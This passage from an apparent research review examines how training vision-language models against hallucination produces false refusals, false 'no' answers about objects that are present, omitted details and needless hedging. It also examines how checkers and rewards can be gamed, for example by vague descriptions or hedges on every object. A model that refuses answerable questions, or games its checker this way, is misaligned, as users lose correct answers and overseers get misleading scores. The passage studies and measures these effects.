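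Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the second stage of Qwen's training with different sets of examples, which shows where the false abstention comes from. In this table, the mirage rate covers all three kinds of invalid image, and the last two columns cover questions paired with their correct images.

| Training examples | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
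| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Correct and blank | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct and different-domain | 41.1% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
| Correct and same-domain | 30.9% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 12.8% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

Training the model to decline blank images caused no false abstention, because blank images are easy to tell apart from real ones. False abstention grew when the images it had to decline looked more like the ones it had to answer about. Mislabelled data doesn't seem to be the cause, since an audit found that only 2 of the 3,000 same-domain images plausibly showed what the question asked about. But two human annotators disagreed about how to judge the responses to 46 of 140 same-domain items, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones,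 so these cases are hard for people as well.

The last row helps check whether a stock refusal will spread to every image. The model learned the same refusal sentence from questions that the correct image couldn't answer, and then declined only 0.4% of answerable questions. But it still answered most questions about wrong images, so it had probably learned to recognize unanswerable wording and paid little attention to whether the image matched the question. If so, training on MoHoBench questions could also seem harmless because the model learns to rely on wording.

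The accuracy column shows that comparing a model only with the original can hide over-abstention. Training on the full set of examples raised accuracy from 49.0% to 51.8%, even though the model now declined 22.2% of answerable questions. Training on the correct images alone raised accuracy to 56.2%, so the refusals cancelled more than half of the gain from practice on the questions. A similar effect may explain why the model trained in both stages stayed within a point of the original's accuracy on two outside benchmarks, MMStar and HallusionBench.

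Variation between training runs is a serious problem for this line of research. False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed. Of two runs on InternVL3-8B, the first had 6.2% false abstention and 49.6% of answers correct, while the second had 44.3% and 35.9%. Wang and colleagues and Song and colleagues report a single figure for each method, and Suresh and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect the choice of test images, not repeated training. Differences of a few points between methods in those studies may therefore be due to variation between training runs rather than to the methods.

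The runs seem to differ mainly in how readily the model declines, and much less in how well it tells valid images from invalid ones. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the score of the token that begins a refusal until two of the Qwen runs had the same false abstention rate. Their mirage rates then differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before. In one run, the adjustment cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. Developers can correct some false abstention after training if they measure it, but if they test only on invalid inputs, they would pick the most cautious run as the best.

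### Preferring a correct answer to a refusal

Preference pairs can mark a refusal as wrong by ranking a correct answer above it, which supervised training cannot do. In both studies that used such pairs, the models kept more of their correct answers than with supervised training. Averaged over the four test sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 52.7% correct answers after Wang and colleagues' preference method, CA-DPO, and 41.9% after the supervised method, IDK-IT.

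CA-DPO keeps more correct answers than IDK-IT partly because it refuses less often. But its refusals also seem to fall more often on questions it would have answered wrongly. For every hundred A-OKVQA questions, IDK-IT refused about 19 more than CA-DPO did, and gave 17 fewer correct answers but only 2 fewer wrong ones.

Song and colleagues tested their 7B models on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions not used in training, with a prompt that invited the models to admit ignorance. The supervised model refused unknown questions amounting to 35.5% of the whole set, and the ORPO model 35.7%. At these nearly equal refusal rates, the ORPO model got 28.1% of all questions right and the supervised model 24.0%. The original model got 30.3% right, so training on preference pairs reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

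Neither study isolates the effect of the pairs in which a refusal is the rejected response. CA-DPO differs from IDK-IT in its loss, the amount of data and its use of the mixed questions. Wang and colleagues compared pair types but kept these pairs in every version, and all of Song and colleagues' preference methods included them too. A direct test would run DPO on the same questions with and without these pairs, then count refusals on answerable questions that the original model got right. Each version would need several runs, because two runs of Ahmed and colleagues' recipe on InternVL3-8B differed by 38 points on the same data.

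## Experiments that train against hallucination without teaching refusal

Training on better-grounded answers can make a model more cautious even when none of the preferred responses is a refusal. In published experiments, several models trained this way became more likely to say an object was absent when it was in the image, and some left more out of their descriptions. The papers on four such methods give no separate count of refusals to answerable questions, so it is unknown whether those increased too.

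### What the papers measured

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HA-DPO, an early method. A vision-language model describes a photograph, GPT-4 checks the description against detailed human annotations and corrects it, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. GPT-4 also rewrites both versions in its own style, so that the model doesn't simply learn to prefer that style.

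*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also trains on corrections, using a method called OPA-DPO. (HII-DPO is by a different Yang.) *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead samples new responses from the model throughout training and trains the model to prefer those that agree best with a reference answer.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluVL-DPO, which includes questions about objects that aren't in the image. The preferred response to such a question is that the object is missing. This answer is correct but closer to a refusal than the corrected descriptions in HA-DPO and OPA-DPO.

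| Method | Refusals on answerable questions | "Yes" answers about objects |
|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | Not reported | "Yes" share, before and after training |
| OPA-DPO | Not reported | Not reported, but accuracy and precision allow a calculation |
| OViP | Not reported | Not reported, only a combined score |
| HalluVL-DPO | Counted together with denials that the object is there | Accuracy on present and absent objects, before and after |

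The models may have refused even where the middle column is blank. Some preferred responses may also contain accidental refusals, and Yang and colleagues don't describe checking for them. Four papers are too few to show how often researchers in this field skip the measurement.

### Saying "no" to objects that are there

Much of the available evidence comes from yes/no questions. POPE, a common benchmark in this research, consists of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" can't abstain, so if it becomes more cautious about saying that an object is present, it will answer "no" more often.

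A false "no" is an error, not an abstention, but it still withholds something the image shows, and an accuracy score can hide it completely. Suppose a model answers 200 questions such as "Is there a clock in the picture?", and the object is present for 100 of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the object is present | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| "Yes" when the object is absent | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
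| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| "Yes" share | 55% | 45% |
| Precision (share of "yes" answers that are right) | 82% | 89% |

The higher precision looks like a success against hallucination, but the model has given up ten correct "yes" answers to avoid ten false ones. The missing figure is recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms, which fell from 90% to 80%. On a test where half of the objects are present, anyone can calculate it from the other two:

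$$\text{recall} = 2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{"yes" share}$$

By this formula, HA-DPO cut the recall of LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE from 90.7% to 87.7%, while accuracy rose by one or two points. Recall fell further for InstructBLIP-13B, also from 2023, from 93.9% to 86.1%. On the part of POPE where the absent objects are chosen at random, its accuracy rose only from 88.7% to 89.8%, while the share of questions it answered "yes" fell from 55% to 46%.

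MiniGPT-4 lost the most recall, from 99.8% to 78.3%, but it clearly improved. Before training, it answered "yes" to more than 98% of all questions, so a "yes" was almost uninformative. Training raised its accuracy on the random objects from 51% to 86%.

### Training on corrected responses

To build the data for OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 respond to 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, rated each sentence for hallucination and rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. In one description it replaced a "potted plant" with a "vase with flowers". The researchers told it to make the response as informative as possible and to change a sentence only when certain that it was wrong, which gave it no reason to add hedges.

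DPO has trouble learning such corrections directly, because a sentence that LLaVA would almost never write tends to stay rare after training. Yang and colleagues therefore first use supervised fine-tuning to train LLaVA on the corrected responses and on reference answers from an existing dataset. They then run DPO on the fine-tuned model, using its original copy as the reference model.

In a check on 200 heavily corrected responses, plain DPO left their average log-probability almost unchanged, while the two-step version raised it considerably.

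On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6%. The share of each image's objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a "somewhat conservative strategy that avoids uncertain assertions" and say it may omit ambiguous details.

They counted the missing objects, but not how many of them were ambiguous. For that they rely on a handful of example descriptions, and they say the omitted details are often not central to the image. But in one example, which shows a young man on concrete steps looking at his phone, the trained model mentions the graffiti, his backpack and the car park but omits the phone, which seems central.

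Some of the lost detail probably comes from a part of the DPO stage that, as in mDPO, makes a good description less likely when 30% of the image's pixels are masked. When Yang and colleagues removed this part, the share of objects mentioned rose from 47.9% to 50.7% for the 7B model and from 48.3% to 53.1% for the 13B model. When they gave it five times its usual weight, the 7B model mentioned only 43.5%, and they called such settings "overly conservative". These results are better evidence for the argument about altered images than the earlier comparison with mDPO, which had pointed the other way. However, about one description in six got stuck repeating itself after this part was removed, which complicates the comparison.

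Yang and colleagues also tested several released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the hardest part of POPE, where the absent objects it asks about often appear in similar scenes. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracy and precision they report. POVID trains the model to prefer a correct response over the same response with errors inserted. RLAIF-V uses a second model to judge which of the model's own responses contains fewer errors.

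| Training | Accuracy | "Yes" share | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 44.7% | 79.6% | 9.7% |
| POVID | 84.8% | 44.6% | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| HA-DPO | 84.9% | 43.2% | 78.1% | 8.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 81.6% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 3.5% |
| OPA-DPO, supervised step only | 82.5% | 35.9% | 68.4% | 3.3% |
| OPA-DPO | 82.6% | 35.7% | 68.3% | 3.1% |

After OPA-DPO training, the model gave about 169 fewer correct "yes" answers on these 3,000 questions and about 99 fewer false ones. The original model already said "yes" slightly too rarely on this test, and training made it say "yes" even less often. Yang and colleagues note the drop in "yes" answers but write that it raises accuracy on positive samples and lowers it on negative ones. That is backwards if "positive" means that the object is present.

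Almost all of the shift towards "no" happened in the supervised step, before DPO introduced any rejected responses. Object coverage rose to 52.8% after the supervised step and fell only during DPO. The 13B model shows the same pattern. The reluctance to say "yes" and the drop in object coverage therefore seem to have different causes, and a researcher who measured only one could blame the wrong stage of training.

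The original LLaVA confirmed 79.6% of present objects here but 90.7% in Zhao and colleagues' paper, on the same part of the same benchmark. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the gap. Recall figures are therefore comparable only within a single study.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that their model had learned to reject false premises. When asked to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball, the original model invents one, while the model trained with OPA-DPO points out the mistake. Their description of the training data doesn't mention such questions, so the model may have learned this from the corrections. However, they show only three examples and no counts, and they don't test whether the model still describes the outfit when there is a girl in the picture.

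### Questions that take an object for granted

Khayatan and colleagues ran that matching test. They first measured how often a model accepts the false premise of a question like "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" when the batter has no cap. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B avoided affirming the missing object in only 5.85% of cases, compared with 83.5% after HalluVL-DPO training.

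That score doesn't distinguish corrections from evasive replies. The judge model had instructions to count any uncertain or ambiguous response as not claiming the object, so a model that answered every question with "I can't determine that" would score close to 100%.

The matching figures come from another benchmark, CP-Bench, which has 750 questions about absent objects and 750 about present ones. When the object is present, a response fails if it says the object is absent or refuses to answer. The weighted version of HalluVL-DPO in the table gives more weight to training pairs whose two responses clearly disagree, for instance about whether an object is present.

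| Model and training | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted | "Yes" to present objects | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 0.5% | 100% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| HalluVL-DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 73.5% | 72.4% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 19.2% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 86.9% |
| HalluVL-DPO | 63.4% | 75.3% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
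| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 75.0% | 69.6% | 92.0% | 87.2% |

LLaVA accepted all of the true presuppositions before training but failed to accept about a quarter of them afterward. Khayatan and colleagues report this result but don't discuss it. They write that the method largely preserves general performance, and Qwen's results on general benchmarks support this. But LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 65.5% to 62.7%, and its score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions, fell from 38.0 to 34.5.

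LLaVA did learn to distinguish true presuppositions from false ones to some extent. It used to accept almost all of both, and it now accepts 75.5% of the true ones and 28.8% of the false ones. If wrongly rejecting an object is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the training helps users only when more than about 26% of their questions assume an absent object is present. Most people asking about their own photographs probably make that mistake much less often.

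The 24.5% of true presuppositions that LLaVA no longer accepts includes flat denials as well as refusals, so it doesn't measure over-abstention. Some of the lost answers may also have been wrong anyway, since a model can accept that a cap exists and still misread its logo.

Qwen's results show why a yes/no test isn't enough. After the unweighted training, Qwen confirmed present objects as often as before when asked about them directly, and its POPE accuracy rose slightly. But on open questions, the share of true presuppositions it accepted fell by 13 percentage points.

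Unbalanced data doesn't seem to explain the loss. HalluVL-DPO used as many pairs about true presuppositions as about false ones, and many of the rejected responses in the true-presupposition pairs denied an object that was there. In the toy calculation for DPO, equal numbers of the two kinds of pair should cancel out the general push towards denial. But LLaVA began by accepting every presupposition, so its score on true ones could only stay the same or fall.

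### Better eyesight or a stricter threshold

A model can say "no" more often because it has become better at detecting absent objects, or because it now demands more evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two with a quantity called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{"yes" rate for present objects}) - z(\text{"yes" rate for absent objects})$$

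The function $z$ converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger d′ means the model better distinguishes present from absent objects, while a stricter threshold lowers both rates and leaves d′ unchanged. This assumes that the model's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only approximately true.

In a small experiment, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on 9,000 pairs of responses at a time and varied how the two responses in a pair differed. In some pairs, both responses mention the same objects but disagree about details such as colour. In others, one response mentions an object that the other doesn't. The absent objects are plausible, like a baseball cap at a baseball game.

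| Training pairs | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to plausible absent objects | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 41.5% | 1.85 |
| Differ in details | 88.4% | 25.2% | 1.86 |
| Half of each | 80.8% | 15.3% | 1.89 |
| Differ in objects | 74.7% | 11.1% | 1.89 |
| Full HalluVL-DPO data | 87.4% | 23.5% | 1.87 |

The values of d′ are nearly identical, so on these questions training made LLaVA stricter but hardly improved its ability to tell what is in the picture. OPA-DPO did slightly better on POPE, where d′ rose from 2.12 to 2.34, but much of its change also came from a stricter threshold.

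Some strictness was justified, because the original LLaVA said "yes" when asked about two in five plausible but absent objects. If present and absent objects were equally common, training on pairs that differ in details would raise its accuracy from 76.7% to 81.6%. Training on pairs that differ in objects would raise it to almost the same level, 81.8%, but that model wrongly answers "no" for a quarter of the objects that are present.

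Khayatan and colleagues attribute this kind of caution to the mix of answers, since the preferred response says "no" in more of the pairs that differ in objects. If they are right, developers can control it by choosing the mix, provided they measure how often the model answers "yes" about objects that are present.

### Losses on general questions

Accuracy on ordinary questions roughly indicates how much open refusal there could be. Liu and colleagues compared the released 7B models from four earlier projects with the original LLaVA on four general benchmarks, including TextVQA and MMStar. Summed across the four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for HA-DPO, 11.8 for OPA-DPO, 6.7 for RLAIF-V and 7.4 for HALVA, another method against hallucination.

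That is an average loss of about two or three points per benchmark. Wang and colleagues' supervised refusal training lowered the same LLaVA model's scores by between 9 and 23 points on each of their four test sets. The benchmarks differ, and new correct answers could offset some refusals, but refusal on that scale would be obvious in the scores. A smaller rise in refusals could still account for part of the two- or three-point loss.

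The obvious alternative is that the model has lost general ability. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that plain DPO often causes such a loss because the model overfits to pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart. They divided held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew much faster for the easy pairs. To counter this, they raise β, the setting that keeps a model close to its reference, by up to a factor of two for the easiest pairs.

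This is nearly the opposite of the weighted version of HalluVL-DPO, which emphasises pairs with a clear contrast. That weighting made LLaVA less likely to confirm objects that were present and to accept presuppositions that were true. The two papers define contrast differently, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' warning.

OViP, Liu and colleagues' own method, avoided most of the losses. After one round of training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's total accuracy on the general benchmarks rose by 0.9 points, and the model mentioned slightly more of each image's objects (51.1%, up from 50.0%). The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 7.1% to 4.0%. OPA-DPO reduced that share further, to 2.4%, but its descriptions covered only 45.2% of objects.

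The way OViP chooses its preferred responses may help it avoid teaching refusal. A language model scores each response from 0 to 10 against a reference answer, and a preferred response normally needs at least 6. A refusal to read a legible clock should therefore score badly, whereas a judge that only checks for false statements would not penalize it. OViP also differs in using fresh samples and artificial images, so its results can't be attributed to the scoring alone. Even plain DPO kept object coverage above 50% with fresh samples.

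Counting the refusals directly wouldn't require any new training. Yang and colleagues have released both OPA-DPO models, and the original LLaVA models are public. Someone could give each OPA-DPO model and its original the same open-ended questions, keep the questions the original answers correctly, and count how many of those the OPA-DPO model refuses.

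## Hedged wording in image descriptions

A model can lower its measured hallucination rate by hedging its claims if the checker lets hedged claims pass. Some checkers treat a hedged claim like an unhedged one, some don't count it as an error, and some penalise the hedge itself, so training against hallucination could produce more hedges or fewer depending on the checker used. Hedges can also be legitimate, because a reader who can't see the image may want to know which details are doubtful.

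### One needless hedge and four checkers

Suppose a photograph shows a plainly red car, and a model describes it as "possibly a red or orange car".

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CHAIR measure. It matches each word of a description against a list of synonyms for 80 everyday objects, then uses human annotations to check whether each matched object is in the photograph. One CHAIR score is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and another is the share of sentences that mention an absent object.

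CHAIR doesn't check colours or hedges, so if an image shows a red car, "a red car", "possibly a red car" and even "a blue car" all get a perfect score. However, *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that CHAIR can mistake the adjective "orange" for a noun, and the fruit is one of the 80 objects it checks for. If it does, half of the objects in "a red or orange car" would count as hallucinated, and this hedged description would score worse than the false "a blue car".

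CHAIR counts "possibly a Frisbee" as a hallucination if the image contains no Frisbee. Training a model to lower its CHAIR score would therefore reward it for leaving out doubtful objects, but not for adding "possibly" to them.

Petryk and colleagues consider such penalties unfair and designed a measure, ALOHa, to avoid them. A language model lists the objects in a description, along with attributes such as colour, and marks any that are hedged. ALOHa drops the hedged objects and compares the rest with human captions and the output of an object detector. For a phrase like "fork or knife", only one of the two has to be present. The description's score is that of its worst-matching object. In the car example, "possibly" would remove the car from the check. If a description had "possibly" before every object, ALOHa would have nothing to penalise.

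The other two checkers come from *ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026), a paper about training models to write long image descriptions. It uses a strict judge to give rewards during training and a more lenient one to count errors afterwards. Both judges are Google's Gemini 3 Pro with different instructions.

The lenient judge compares the model's description with one written by a person, then checks each discrepancy against the image. It labels the model's claim as verified, false or ambiguous, and only false claims count as hallucinations. Its instructions contain no rule about hedges. A red car doesn't contradict "possibly a red or orange car", so the judge probably wouldn't count the phrase as a hallucination, though it might record the definite colour as a missing fact.

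Under the strict judge's instructions, a hedge such as "possibly A" or "A or B" is an error if the image clearly shows a particular colour, object or position, but acceptable if the image itself is ambiguous. The instructions also give "several Chinese characters" as an example of an evasive description when the text is recognisable.

The entries in this table are inferences from the checkers' rules, not results of running them.

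| Description of a plainly red car | CHAIR | ALOHa | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red car" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "possibly a red or orange car" | Passes, unless "orange" counts as a fruit | Not checked | Probably passes | Error |
| "a blue car" | Passes | Lower score | Hallucination | Error |
| "a car" | Passes | Passes | Missing fact, if the human description gives the colour | Omission, if the other description gives the colour |

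Only the strict judge clearly penalises the needless hedge. But it decides whether the image is clear from what it can distinguish itself, and the model in training may distinguish less. If that model can't tell red from orange, its hedge accurately reflects its uncertainty, but the judge still marks it as an error. The same difference between what the image shows and what the model can distinguish complicates the definition of over-abstention.

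### How ClaimDiff-RL rewards a description

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model, on Gemini's descriptions of two million images. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 of those images. The model wrote eight descriptions of each image, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

To set the reward, the strict judge receives the image, the model's description and a reference description written by Gemini. It lists the differences between the two descriptions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each one against the image to decide whether the model, the reference, both or neither got it right. The reference mainly serves to suggest what to check and can itself be wrong.

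The judge labels each error with a specific type, such as a colour hallucination or an omitted detail, and a severity. False claims have severity 3, missing or incomplete facts have severity 2, and matters of style or impression have severity 1. The default weights for severities 3, 2 and 1 are 1.6, 1.25 and 1.

The paper tests two ways of turning the errors into a reward. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the total weight of the model's errors, $E_B$ the total weight of the reference's errors, and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight. Then

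$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2\,w_{\max} D} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{w_{\max} D}$$

where "actor" is the paper's term for the model in training.

Suppose the judge finds four differences. The model made one false claim and omitted one fact, for a total of 2.85, and the reference made one false claim, for 1.6. The relative reward is 0.5 − 1.25/12.8, or about 0.40, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or about 0.55.

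If the judge finds no differences, the description gets a fixed neutral reward. Without that rule, a description with no recorded errors could get the full actor-only reward of 1. A short or noncommittal description contains few claims that the judge could dispute, so the model could learn to write descriptions with almost no information. However, an excellent description that matches the reference in every respect also gets only the neutral reward.

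The actor-only formula has a second safeguard that the paper doesn't discuss. A correct detail missing from the reference can count as a difference without counting as an error. One false claim among four differences gives a reward of 0.75, but one among eight gives 0.875. The model can therefore make up for a false claim by adding correct details, but not by leaving details out.

### A penalty for too many hedges

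On top of the judge's verdict, the researchers multiply the reward by a penalty that depends only on the wording:

$$R \leftarrow R \times \exp\big(-c \times \max(0,\ n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases in the description, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is a free quota of one hedge for every 90 words, rounded down. The constant $c$ is 0.1, which the researchers chose without tuning.

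A 200-word description has a quota of two hedges. If it contains seven, five are in excess and the reward is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, so a reward of 0.55 would fall to 0.33. With one excess hedge, it would fall to 0.50.

A program counts the hedges by searching for four kinds of phrase:

- expressions of doubt, such as "possibly", "perhaps", "seems", "appears" and "might be";
- approximations, such as "about", "around", "roughly" and "some kind of";
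- alternatives between objects, colours or numbers, such as "red or orange";
- denials of certainty, such as "not clearly" and "hard to tell".

"Possibly a red or orange car" probably counts as two hedges, one for "possibly" and one for the alternatives.

Unlike the strict judge, this program does not use the image, so it counts a warranted hedge the same as an evasive one. The paper's own example of a phrase it should catch is "a man or a woman" when both are equally plausible. The listed word "around" might also match "a fence around the garden". The quota limits the harm, but an image with many unclear details could easily need more than two hedges in 200 words. The program also misses vague wording that uses none of the listed phrases, such as "a car in a warm colour", and the paper acknowledges that models may learn to hedge in ways the program doesn't detect.

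To test the penalty, the researchers trained the model with the relative reward alone and with the penalty added. The model used 1.75 hedges per hundred words without the penalty and 0.89 with it. In a 250-word description, that is a drop from about four hedges to about two, which is the number allowed without penalty at that length.

The drop in hedging hardly changed the number of errors the lenient judge counted. In a separate comparison in the paper, using the same reward and weights, the model averaged 1.60 hallucinations and 0.76 missing facts per description before the penalty was added, and 1.52 and 0.80 with it. If most of the hedges had covered mistaken claims, removing them should have exposed more hallucinations or led the model to omit more facts.

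Another measure points slightly the other way. On 3,000 other images, the model made 0.52 more errors per description than the reference without the penalty, and 0.68 more with it. Perhaps some hedges were warranted, and the model made mistakes when it had to commit. The increase may also be due to variation between training runs, which Ahmed and colleagues found to be large in refusal training.

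The comparison shows that a penalty can reduce hedging. Because both models compared were trained, it doesn't show whether training against hallucination had increased hedging. Testing that would require the hedge rate of the model before reinforcement learning.

### Shorter descriptions and missing facts

The same paper has stronger evidence that training can make descriptions less informative. The researchers also trained the model with a simpler reward, in which Gemini gives each description a single score from 0 to 10. Gemini sees the reference description in only one of the two versions of this reward. The starting model, images and training settings were the same as for the claim-by-claim rewards.

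Both single-score rewards quickly reduced hallucinations, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more facts. The effect was greater without the reference. The descriptions stayed longer with the claim-by-claim rewards. The relative reward kept omissions low, and the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large increase in omissions.

A separate benchmark that tests descriptions for details such as colours, counts and text shows the same pattern. Its F1 scores combine the share of the model's details that are correct with the share of the image's details that the model covers.

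| Training | Average F1 | F1 for counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim by claim, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Claim by claim, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

The researchers instructed the single-score judge to consider how much of the image the description covers and to penalise needless hedging, but also to treat hallucination as worse than omission. Missing facts are also harder for a judge to detect than false ones. Without the human description, the judge that counts errors found only 0.44 missing facts per description, compared with 0.80 when it had one. A judge that misses nearly half of the omissions gives the model an incentive to leave things out.

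This is better evidence of caution than OPA-DPO's omitted details, because only the reward differed between the versions. It also fits the prediction that a model trained without refusals would start leaving out details before it started refusing openly, although the paper doesn't measure refusals.

Even with claim-by-claim checking, the weights determine how cautious the model becomes. The researchers varied them for the relative reward, without the hedging penalty:

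| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per description | Missing facts per description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the strongest weights, descriptions contained an average of 0.86 fewer hallucinations than with equal weights, but they also left out 0.43 more facts, or about one for every two hallucinations avoided.

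The direction of the change follows from a short calculation. Suppose the image clearly shows a car's colour, but the model is unsure and has a probability $p$ of guessing right. A wrong guess costs $w_3$, and leaving the colour out costs $w_2$ if the judge notices. Guessing is cheaper on average when

$$(1-p)\,w_3 < w_2, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 1 - \frac{w_2}{w_3}$$

With equal weights the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than an omission. The threshold is about 0.22 with the default weights and 0.25 with the strongest. A needless hedge might be worse than either a guess or an omission, because the judge's instructions suggest labeling it as an error such as "color_hallucination". If the judge also gives it severity 3, the hedge receives a penalty of $w_3$ every time, while a guess receives that penalty only when it is wrong.

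These thresholds are well below the 0.5 that applies when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. A strict rule against hedging can therefore teach a model to state guesses as facts, which is close to the problem that training against hallucination is meant to fix.

### How reliable the judge is

Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels for hallucinations and missing facts, and 87% were correct. They judged labels Gemini had already produced, so the figure is probably a poor measure of how many errors Gemini overlooked. The paper also doesn't separately report how accurately Gemini judged whether a hedge was needless, which matters most here.

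The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 count the errors in 480 descriptions, 160 from each of three models. Its counts per description correlated with Gemini's at 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for missing facts, where 1 would mean that both judges ranked the descriptions in the same order. Agreement on omissions is weak, so small differences, such as between 0.76 and 0.80 missing facts, are not very reliable.

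For hallucinations, the judges agreed more about the model before reinforcement learning (0.651) than about the two models trained with claim-by-claim rewards (0.459 and 0.452). The paper's explanation is that training removed the obvious errors and left subtle ones. Another possibility is that the models learned to satisfy Gemini in particular, since Gemini also gave the rewards and wrote the reference descriptions. Human counts of errors before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

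### The case for hedging

*IC3* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023) deliberately encourages hedging. An image-captioning model writes ten different captions for a photograph, and GPT-3, an older text-only model, combines them into one sentence without seeing the photograph. The prompt states that the captions may be incorrect, instructs GPT-3 to identify when it isn't sure, and supplies the opening words of the answer, "I'm not sure, but the image is likely of". If some captions mention a car and others a truck, the final sentence can hedge between the two.

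One study removed the wording about uncertainty from its prompt and had people compare the captions produced with and without it for 200 photographs. The raters chose which caption was more helpful to someone who can't see the image and which was more correct. In a second comparison, GPT-3 combined captions written by people. Some judgements were ties.

| Source of the captions | Prompt | Captions with a hedge | Preferred as more helpful | Preferred as more correct |
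|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Invites uncertainty | 62.5% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| Model | Doesn't | 4.0% | 43.6% | 18.2% |
| People | Invites uncertainty | 52.0% | 34.7% | 53.0% |
| People | Doesn't | 0% | 28.8% | 26.2% |

The large gain in correctness is partly due to the hedged wording itself, since "possibly a dog" is hard to call wrong even if the animal is a cat. Helpfulness ratings are the better test of whether hedging is worthwhile, and the gain in helpfulness was only 6 to 8 percentage points. Still, if hedges had made the captions much less useful, helpfulness should have shown a loss.

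The hedges may account for only part of the improvement. The wording that Chan and colleagues removed also indicated to GPT-3 that the captions might be wrong, which could have led it to leave out unlikely details. A fairer test would delete only words such as "possibly" from the hedged caption.

Hedges based on disagreement have some justification. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) found that four older captioning models were more likely to hallucinate an object when they were less certain of their next word. A model's uncertainty can therefore indicate which claims are doubtful. But putting that uncertainty into words can produce poor descriptions. Chan and colleagues report that if half the captions mention a dog and the other half a cat, GPT-3 may conclude that the photograph shows both. In another example, the caption for a plated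 dessert lists an ice cream cake, a pancake, a crepe cake and a stack of pancakes.

### Readers who can't see the image

The raters in that study were online workers who could check each hedge against the photograph, but the people who most need image descriptions can't. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that once users suspect a hallucination, they can't easily tell which part of the description is real. Their trust also depends on the stakes; one participant, for example, would double-check anything about medicine.

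In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a form of hedging with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI-generated image descriptions. Their system asks three models to describe an image three times each and compares the nine descriptions. One display merges them into a single text, so that "the chair is red" becomes "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". Another summarises where the models agree and disagree. By default, both show how many descriptions support each version.

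With these two displays together, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the variations, and 11 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements as their favourite.

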